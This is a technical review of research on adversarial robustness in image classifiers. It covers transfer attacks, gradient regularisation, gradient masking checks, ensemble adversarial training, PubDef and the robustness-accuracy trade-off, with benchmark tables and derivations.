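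Zhang and colleagues also found that smoothness and alignment together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success among surrogates, depending on the target and the attack budget. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation between alignment and success fell from 0.91 at a budget of $4/255$ to 0.76 at $16/255$, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The training methods also differ in other ways, so these correlations don't prove that the two properties cause the differences in transfer.

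Springer and colleagues' account of ignored features gives another reason for the loss of alignment. If a very robust surrogate ignores a feature, its gradient has almost no component along that feature, so its cosine with the gradient of an ordinary target that uses the feature falls. Alignment should fall less, or even rise, when the target is also robust. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' measurements, in which an adversarially trained VGG-16 had an average cosine of 0.131 with an ordinary surrogate and 0.178 with an adversarially trained one.

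All the penalised surrogates stayed above 90% accuracy on unaltered images, so their penalties were fairly mild. A penalty strong enough to be a serious defence may make a network a worse surrogate against ordinary targets than a milder penalty would, just as large adversarial-training budgets make worse surrogates than smaller ones.

The pattern also partly holds for commercial image-recognition services. At $8/255$, Alibaba Cloud's service misclassified 18.6% of the adversarial examples from an ordinary ImageNette surrogate. The rate was 35.0% for a surrogate with light adversarial training, 15.6% for one with heavy adversarial training and 48.8% for one with an input-gradient penalty. The penalty raised the success rate from 30.0% to 45.8% on Baidu's service, but only from 9.4% to 10.4% on Amazon's. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* had earlier found no strong link between adversarial training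 and transfer to such services.

### Can a less smooth target be safer?

If smooth surrogates have gradients similar to those of other smooth models, a defender might do better with a target that isn't smooth. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) argue that this is true for transfer attacks, but that a smooth target is better against query attacks. They varied ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and used no explicit penalty. A low learning rate tends to produce a network with higher curvature.

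They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at $8/255$ with a transfer attack and a query attack. The transfer attack used ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was limited to 500 queries. The table gives accuracies for single networks. The row labelled "tuned" comes from an automatic search over the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size.

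| Target | Clean | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Tuned settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The first four rows support the claim. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under transfer attack by 48 percentage points but halved accuracy under query attack. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attack from 11% to 20% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

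The last row is strong evidence against a general rule that smoother targets are more vulnerable to transferred attacks. Adversarial training makes networks smoother, but the adversarially trained target did better than the tuned one against both attacks, and its clean accuracy was almost the same.

The theory behind the claim has a gap too. Zimmer and Karame start from the upper bound on transfer in *TRS* and give each model its own term. The target's term is

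$$\frac{\bar L_t}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B_t\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+R_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\sigma_t\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the target's highest curvature, $L_{\min}$ and the gradient limit $B_t$ now describe the target alone, and the other symbols are as before. They state that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. But a larger $\sigma_t$ makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. With $\bar L_t=0.05$, $L_{\min}=5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $B_t=4$ and parallel gradients, raising $\sigma_t$ from 0.8 to 2 lifts this term from 6.3% to 10%. It drops to 4.6% only if the gradients also become perpendicular.

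The claim therefore depends on a loss of alignment, which Zimmer and Karame measured. The median cosine between a target and a fixed surrogate was about 0.25 when the target was trained at a high learning rate, and approached zero when it was trained at a low one. However, they trained that surrogate at the default rate of 0.1, like the ten surrogates used in the attack. An attacker who also trained surrogates at a low learning rate might recover some of the alignment.

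Their results also qualify the prediction that smaller gradients always help the target. To first order, the damage is proportional to the size of the target's gradient times its alignment with the surrogate's. If a change in training multiplies the gradient size by $a$ and the alignment by $b$, it reduces the damage only when $ab<1$. Suppose a low learning rate cuts the cosine from 0.25 to 0.05. The damage then falls as long as the target's gradient grows less than fivefold. A smaller gradient is sure to help only if alignment and the correct label's lead in score stay the same.

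Strong regularisation can shrink a target's gradients by a much larger factor than it can increase their alignment with the surrogate's. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet measurements, the adversarially trained network's gradients were about 105 times smaller than the ordinary network's. The cosine between gradients of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary networks was 0.14, so it could rise at most about sevenfold. The comparison is rough because it combines different datasets and norms, and because the lead in score may shrink along with the gradient. Still, it suggests why an adversarially trained target can resist transfer well even if its gradients align better with the surrogate's.

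The conflict between the two kinds of attack can arise only while some change within the attacker's budget still fools the target, as it does for ordinary networks at $8/255$. In discussing query attacks, Zimmer and Karame argue that lower curvature increases the size of the smallest change that can cause an error. If that size exceeds the budget, a transfer attack must fail as well, whatever surrogate it uses.

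Training the members of an ensemble on different data also reduced transfer. Zimmer and Karame trained each of seven networks on a separate seventh of the CIFAR-10 training images and averaged their outputs. At the default learning rate, this ensemble had 63% accuracy under transfer attack and 41% under query attack, compared with 0% and 26% for a single network trained on all the images. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 86%, compared with 95% for the single network.

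### When many developers use the same defence

*Defense That Attacks* measures how far adversarial training makes models vulnerable to one another. The researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2/255$. For the transfer tests they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They built examples from 2,000 photographs with a budget of $16/255$. These are the targets' average accuracies:

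| Examples from | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

An attacker who doesn't know how a developer trained the target does better on average with an adversarially trained surrogate. Against that attacker, the defended targets were less accurate than the undefended ones. The defence looks very effective if only a few developers use adversarial training and attackers use ordinary surrogates, but much worse once attackers use surrogates trained in the same way.

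The attack budget was eight times the training budget, which probably exaggerates this reversal. A white-box attack at $5/255$ already cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained targets to between 6% and 13%. Robust surrogates were also not always better, and a closely related architecture can matter more than robustness. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 cut it to 12.0%.

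*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports much lower success rates at a budget of $4/255$ than at $16/255$. At $16/255$, plain PGD examples from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. The difference in architecture may account for some of that gap. Changes of that size can also degrade an image enough to fool many models without revealing any weakness they share. The researchers therefore prefer $4/255$ for untargeted tests, where examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time.

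At a budget of $4/255$, PGD examples transferred 5.8% of the time among four adversarially trained classifiers of different architectures, and 2.8% of the time from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary classifiers. An attack designed for transfer raised the rate against those ordinary classifiers to 14.3% but barely changed the rate among the adversarially trained ones, which was 5.9%. White-box PGD succeeded every time on the ordinary ResNet-50 but only 14–42% of the time on the adversarially trained classifiers. At this budget, adversarial training still protects the model that uses it, even if other developers use it too.

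The researchers found a similar pattern in a system that answers questions about images. They kept its language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary CLIP encoder worked on three adversarially trained encoders only 0–0.6% of the time, but examples built on one of these three worked on the others 6–12% of the time. White-box attacks on the adversarially trained encoders succeeded only 13–14% of the time, so many of the attacks that worked on one probably worked on the others too.

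Purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it, had the highest transfer rates. Examples built through one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers, or with none, 80.4% of the time on average at $4/255$. But all these systems used the same undefended classifier, so the result can't be carried over to regularised models.

A developer who publishes the weights of a defended model gives attackers a ready-made surrogate. Springer and colleagues used published robust networks because training several for ImageNet took too much computing power, and attackers with limited computing power could do the same. Keeping the weights private offers only limited protection, because an attacker who knows the training method can train a similar model. Zhang and colleagues attacked a strongly adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a 69.6% success rate using a ResNet-18 surrogate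 trained by the same method, compared with 22.5% using an ordinary ResNet-18.

Some of the harm falls on developers who have not adopted the defence. In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by a further 6 percentage points on average. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of targeted attacks on CLIP rose from 0.4% to 26.7%.

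Shared weaknesses also undermine defences that switch at random between several models to hide which one is in use. In the image-question system, adversarial examples built on a robust encoder called FARE succeeded 13.8% of the time when the system used FARE and 11.6% when it used SimCLIP, another robust encoder, so switching between the two would stop few of the attacks that work on FARE.

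## How the defences compare under careful testing

A defence can pass a test because the model resists attack or because the attack was too weak. A common cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors.

### Gradient masking and the check for it

Suppose a two-class linear model has inputs $u$ and $v$ and score $z=3u+4v$, and answers correctly whenever $z$ is positive. At an input with $z=2$, the nearest error is an $\ell_2$ distance of $2/5=0.4$ away. Multiplying both weights by 100 leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged, but the score becomes 200 and the size of the loss gradient becomes about $500e^{-200}\approx 7\times10^{-85}$. This rounds to zero in 32-bit precision, so FGSM and PGD leave the input unchanged and the model looks perfectly robust. An attacker who takes the direction from the original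 model and moves the input 0.5 along it lowers the original score to −0.5. The scaled model's score is then −50, so it gives the wrong answer with near certainty.

The standard check for masking compares a direct white-box attack with a transfer attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including building examples on a surrogate. If transferred examples do more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack has missed errors, and the accuracy measured under it is too high. In this example, an attacker who noticed the problem could make the direct attack work again by dividing the score by 100 before computing the gradient.

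Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers found three causes and devised a way round each:

- Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image first. The attacker runs the filter as normal but, when computing gradients, treats it as if it left the image unchanged.
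- Some defences make random changes to the input or the network, so any one gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
- Some defences run the input through a long loop of computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable that avoids the loop.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) describes attacks that reduced the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9% and partially broke a seventh. The two defences that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training, and one of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

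Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs: transferred examples beat direct ones, one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, random sampling finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger budget does not help the attacker, and an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.

A defence can have masked gradients without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient proof that gradients are not masked, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network. Masking can also be partial. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), high white-box accuracy with only fair accuracy under transfer suggests that a defence has both masked some gradients and removed some errors.

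### A masked network on ImageNet

Adversarial training can itself cause masking if the attack used in training is weak. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on one-step attacks. The network misclassified 26.6% of examples from a one-step white-box attack at $\varepsilon=16/256$, but 36.3% of those the same attack produced on an undefended Inception v4, so it fails the check.

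Training on one-step attacks can make a network robust, or it can make the loss curve so sharply around each training image that a single gradient no longer points towards an effective perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the second outcome. The average cosine between the one-step and many-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the defended one. The defended network's gradients were also larger, so its loss had not simply become flat. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the attack's success rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack with two gradient steps.

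In that earlier work, the network's developers considered transfer attacks but judged the network safe because many-step attacks, which fooled it directly, rarely transferred between models. One-step attacks fooled it less often directly, but they did transfer. Checking for masking therefore requires more than one kind of transfer attack.

A transfer test can be too easy to pass if the surrogate has masked gradients. One-step examples built on the defended Inception v3 caused a 31.1% error rate on the undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. An evaluation that builds its attacks only on copies of the defended model could therefore miss stronger attacks from ordinary surrogates. Testing only with ordinary surrogates could miss errors that models trained with the same defence often share.

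### What a careful test now includes

Researchers now expect a defence to face an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which researchers propose defences and stronger attacks later defeat them, often because the attacker knows the defence's mechanism.

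A careful test also includes AutoAttack, which combines variants of PGD with an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary and a query attack called Square, which needs no gradients. Its settings are fixed, so a defender can't weaken it by choosing them badly. Including AutoAttack matters even when the network is undefended. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) report that 20 runs of PGD with 1,000 steps each fooled their undefended network on 9.8% of MNIST images, while AutoAttack at the same budget fooled it on 28.0%. But because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack isn't adaptive and doesn't replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

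Testing a defence against transferred attacks requires several surrogates and strong transfer attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* measures how often attacks built on an undefended ResNet-50 succeed against five defences on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to $16/255$. The table compares a basic attack, which takes repeated gradient-sign steps, with GRA, a newer attack designed to transfer.

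| Defence | Success of the basic attack | Success of GRA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 43.1% |
| HGD, a trained denoiser | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| NRP, a trained purifier | 42.3% | 75.4% |
| DiffPure, a purifier based on an image generator | 8.7% | 41.3% |

The denoiser looks like the best defence under the basic attack but is one of the two worst under GRA. Adversarial training looks poor under the basic attack, but GRA raises the success rate by only 10 points. These success rates include images the model gets wrong without any attack, which probably explains much of the 39.7%, since the basic attack also transferred poorly to most of the undefended models. The benchmark includes no model trained with an input-gradient penalty or virtual adversarial training.

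*Defense That Attacks* proposes a further requirement, that an evaluation should also measure how well attacks built on the defended model transfer to others.

### Regularised models under the check

Input-gradient penalties generally pass the check. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that, as expected, their penalised networks were much weaker against examples built on those same networks than against examples from other kinds of network. However, they measured accuracy only under one-step attacks. Finlay and Oberman's tests, the tests of CURE and the later ImageNet tests with AutoAttack all included an attack that needs no gradients, and some robustness remained.

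A defence can pass the check that white-box attacks do more damage than transferred examples even when its measured white-box accuracy is far too high. The DVERGE ensembles passed with ordinary PGD as the white-box attack, but the adaptive attack MORA later found many errors that PGD had missed and that the transferred examples were too weak to reveal.

Johnson and Rim's defence is a recent case that passes. It regularises a network without computing any input gradients. For the vector $z$ that enters a layer's ReLU units, they write the output as

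$$\sigma(z)=\big(I-vv^\top\big)z,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector along $z-|z|$ and $|z|$ makes every entry positive. The matrix $I-2vv^\top$ is a Householder reflection, a mirror image in the plane perpendicular to $v$. Substituting this expression at every layer and multiplying out splits the network into a part that treats all inputs in the same way and a correction that depends on the input. In a network with $L$ layers, the correction can change the output in at most $L-1$ independent directions.

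For each layer $\ell$, the program takes the difference $\sigma(z_\ell)-z_\ell$ between the values after and before the ReLU units, and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLU units left out. The result, $\phi_\ell$, is a list of changes to the logits. If $f(x)$ is the list of logits and $p(x)$ the list of predicted probabilities, the penalty is

$$R(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x)+\gamma\phi_\ell(x),\;p(x)\big),$$

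where CE is the cross-entropy and $\gamma$ is a random number between −1 and 1. Like virtual adversarial training, the method asks the model to keep its own prediction stable and needs no label for the penalty. But it gets the directions from the forward pass instead of searching for them.

The directions do seem relevant to attacks. There are seven matching directions in the 784-dimensional input space. When Johnson and Rim removed those seven from the perturbations that AutoAttack found, the share of images that fooled the undefended network fell from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%.

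Johnson and Rim tested the regularised network on MNIST with perturbations of up to 7.5% of each image's $\ell_2$ length, or about 0.7 for a typical digit. Its accuracy was 99.5% on clean images, 94.9% under white-box AutoAttack, 97.3% on examples transferred from a second network trained in the same way, and 98.5% on examples transferred from an undefended network. The white-box attack lowered accuracy the most and the undefended network's examples lowered it the least, and they take this as a sign that the robustness does not depend on gradient masking.

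The regularised network lost little accuracy under transfer partly because the attack rarely fooled the surrogates. AutoAttack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 11.1 points, and the same examples lowered the regularised network's by 1.1 points, so about one successful attack in ten transferred. Examples made against the second regularised network lowered the first one's accuracy by 2.3 points. The second network was probably about as robust as the first, which lost 4.6 points under direct attack. If so, about half the attacks that fooled the second network also fooled the first.

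The test is also mild, since the undefended network still had 88.4% accuracy at this budget. With perturbations twice as large, the regularised network's white-box accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15, the figures were 12.6% and 47.8%. The regularised network passes the masking check but is less robust than the adversarially trained network at all but the smallest budgets.

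### Ensemble adversarial training

One defence against transferred adversarial examples is to train on them directly. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the training examples using other fixed, pre-trained networks, so the network being trained can't weaken those examples by changing the shape of its own loss surface.

They trained on ImageNet with one-step examples, which came from either the network itself or the fixed networks, depending on the batch. They then tested against 20 transfer attacks built on three networks not used in training, singly and together, and reported the accuracy under the most successful attack. The budget was again $16/256$.

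| Network and training | Clean | One-step white-box | Worst of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, trained on its own one-step examples | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
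| Inception ResNet v2, trained on its own one-step examples | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

The method raised accuracy on transferred adversarial examples by about 7 points over one-step adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points. It also reduced masking but did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Many-step attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, succeeded against them about as often as against the network trained only on its own examples.

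The Inception ResNet v2 version came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, with 95.3% accuracy on attacked images and 97.9% on unaltered ones, though the organisers had chosen easy images. In the final round, the winning defence also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy against some attacks was as low as 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, made random changes to the image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network. Average accuracy over many attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

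Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical bound on the error under a future transfer attack, but it applies only if that attack isn't much stronger, on average, than those used in training. Attacks have since become much stronger. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that averages the surrogate's gradient over randomly stretched and tilted copies of the image at each step. With an undefended Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of $16/255$, it fooled the three networks from ensemble adversarial training 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of the time, and a network trained with many-step adversarial training 43.0% of the time. The three networks' training had included one-step examples from an Inception v3, so they had learned to resist a particular kind of attack without losing the weaknesses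 it exploits.

### PubDef

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider only attackers who can download any public model and run any known attack on it, but cannot train a surrogate or send the target many queries. Such an attacker chooses a pair, one public model and one attack method, from a finite list.

Transfer attacks can be treated as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks a model to deploy. In a small version with four public models and one attack, PGD, four defended models were each trained against a different public model. If both sides choose at random in the best possible proportions, the defender averages 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against all four did much better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy against each.

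PubDef trains a single model in this way. Its loss on each training image is

$$L(x,y)+L(x'_i,y),$$

where $x'_i$ is an adversarial example made in advance with PGD on a randomly chosen public model. Unlike in standard adversarial training, the defended model's own gradients play no part in making the example.

The choice of public models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues take one from each of four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, models adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget, and models trained to cope with corruptions such as blur. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the $\ell_2$ model lowered accuracy under the worst attack from 88.6% to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it to 56.9%. Adding more models from the same groups raised accuracy by only about one point.

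They tested each defence against all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attacks, and counted only the most successful combination. Half the public models had some form of robust training. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of 264 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS penalty against fixed public models | 86.1% | 49.9% |
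| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |

On ImageNet, PubDef had 78.6% accuracy on clean images and 63.0% under the worst attack, compared with 63.0% and 36.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. An undefended network had 80.4% accuracy on clean images.

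PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 combinations, but its accuracy under the worst attack overall was only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet, than under the attacks used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that it generalises this well because transferable perturbations occupy a small part of the space of possible changes. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from different $\ell_\infty$-trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and those from different $\ell_2$-trained models 0.24. The figure for ordinary models was 0.04, so the explanation fits the robust surrogates better than the ordinary ones.

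PubDef does not protect against stronger attackers. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. Transferred examples do far less damage, so PubDef passes the masking check, but this shows only that its gradients are useful to an attacker. With 1,000 queries, the Square attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8% for PubDef and 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs, an existing defence against query attacks, raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, but lowered PubDef's clean accuracy to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence. They found that combining four public models in one attack worked no better than using the best single model, but they did not try more sophisticated combinations. Neither of the two 2026 sets of tests on defended models includes PubDef, so its resistance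 to the newest attacks is unknown.

### The claim that regularisation is among the best defences

The claim goes back largely to Ross and Doshi-Velez in 2017, whose transfer tests used small greyscale images and one-step attacks. The adversarially trained networks in their comparison had also trained on one-step attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues showed the same year that such training leaves networks open to transferred examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of this result and noted that ensemble adversarial training helped, but they did not test that method. They also left out defences that detect and reject altered images, some of which they counted among the most effective.

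Later versions of the claim concern pairs of networks and larger ensembles. Adam and colleagues tested pairs on MNIST in 2019, and the *TRS* experiments covered larger ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2021.

Sitawarin and colleagues came closest to comparing the defences on equal terms, testing each against the same attacks. Under attack, TRS without adversarial training was less than half as accurate as an adversarially trained network. The original TRS evaluation used only ordinary surrogates, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues also included robust ones, and the $\ell_\infty$-trained models tended to produce the strongest attacks. Applying the TRS penalty between the defended model and fixed public models, which targets outside surrogates directly, raised accuracy from 30.1% to 49.9%, still well below adversarial training. They conclude that making gradients differ is an indirect route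 to robustness, and that training on the transferred examples works better.

Regularisation may still improve adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, TRS with adversarial training had 39.1% accuracy under the worst attack, compared with 32.8% for the best published adversarially trained network with the same architecture as PubDef. PubDef scored 50.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, the combination was 2.1 points worse than adversarial training alone. The networks that used adversarial training alone came from other researchers and had different training recipes, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the regularisation penalty.

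The test favours PubDef, whose designers chose the kind of attacker and trained on some of the same public models. The test also omits the methods in the original claim. No study appears to have tested a single network trained with an input-gradient penalty, virtual adversarial training or a curvature penalty against a comparable range of surrogates and modern transfer attacks, alongside adversarial training and PubDef. The best evidence for such penalties on a large task comes from white-box tests, where the gradient-penalised Swin-B came close to adversarial training on ImageNet.

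## What the methods cost in accuracy and capability

Regularisation usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered inputs. The gradient-penalised Swin-B, for example, lost about 6 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. This loss occurs whether or not anyone is attacking. Researchers disagree about whether it is inherent in the task or comes from current methods of training robust networks.

### Weak features that add up

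Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak ones, which lean very slightly towards it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

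With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their mean becomes $-0.03y$, and the average now indicates the wrong class 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 does not change its sign.

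No cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to get some of the exceptions right, meaning the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. On those inputs it must trust the weak features over the strong one. But when the attacker shifts the weak features of a typical input, the result looks exactly like an exception from the other class. The better a classifier does on real exceptions, the more often the attack fools it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

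$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

A penalty on the input gradient pushes a model to rely on the strong feature. For a linear classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, each unit of weight on a weak feature raises the correct label's score by 0.03 on average but lets the attacker lower it by 0.06. Training against the attack therefore removes those weights and the extra accuracy they gave. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for linear support vector machines. When the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while training against the attack gives $p$ for both.

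The construction also offers a simple explanation of why adversarial examples transfer. Every accurate classifier for this task relies on the weak features, whichever sample of data it learned from, so shifting all of these features against the label fools every such classifier. To stop these attacks, a defender removes the same information that raised accuracy from 95% to over 99%.

Real data need not look like this, but Tsipras and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on MNIST was robust when it used only the pixels that correlated well with the label. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

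### TRADES and the two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The clean error $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across.

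Lowering either clean error or robust error can raise the other. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no clean error, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a clean error of 50% and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

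Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions for the original and altered inputs. As in virtual adversarial training, the search for $x'$ needs no label and starts from a small random change. TRADES then takes many PGD steps, ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

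Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, and for a small network on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1. They measured robust accuracy under white-box PGD:

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
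| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

The first increases in $\beta$ add the most robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only about a quarter of a point across the whole range.

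With a larger network, WRN-34-10, and $\beta=6$, TRADES had 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 95.29% for an ordinary network of the same design. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 56.61%, so its clean error was 15.1% and its boundary error 28.3%. Zhang and colleagues also tried Ross and Doshi-Velez's input-gradient penalty on CIFAR-10. It gave 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so nearly all of its robust error was boundary error. At the strength they used, the penalty was evidently too weak to reduce clean accuracy or to protect against that attack.

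With $\beta=1$, the larger TRADES network had 88.64% clean accuracy, nearly 7 points lower than with ordinary training. Examples transferred from an ordinary network lowered its accuracy by only 1 more point, to 87.60%. Examples from an adversarially trained surrogate lowered it much further, to 70.14%.

Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If transferred examples from ordinary surrogates always fooled the undefended network, the TRADES network would make fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of all inputs were attacks. If a mistake on an attacked input did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%.

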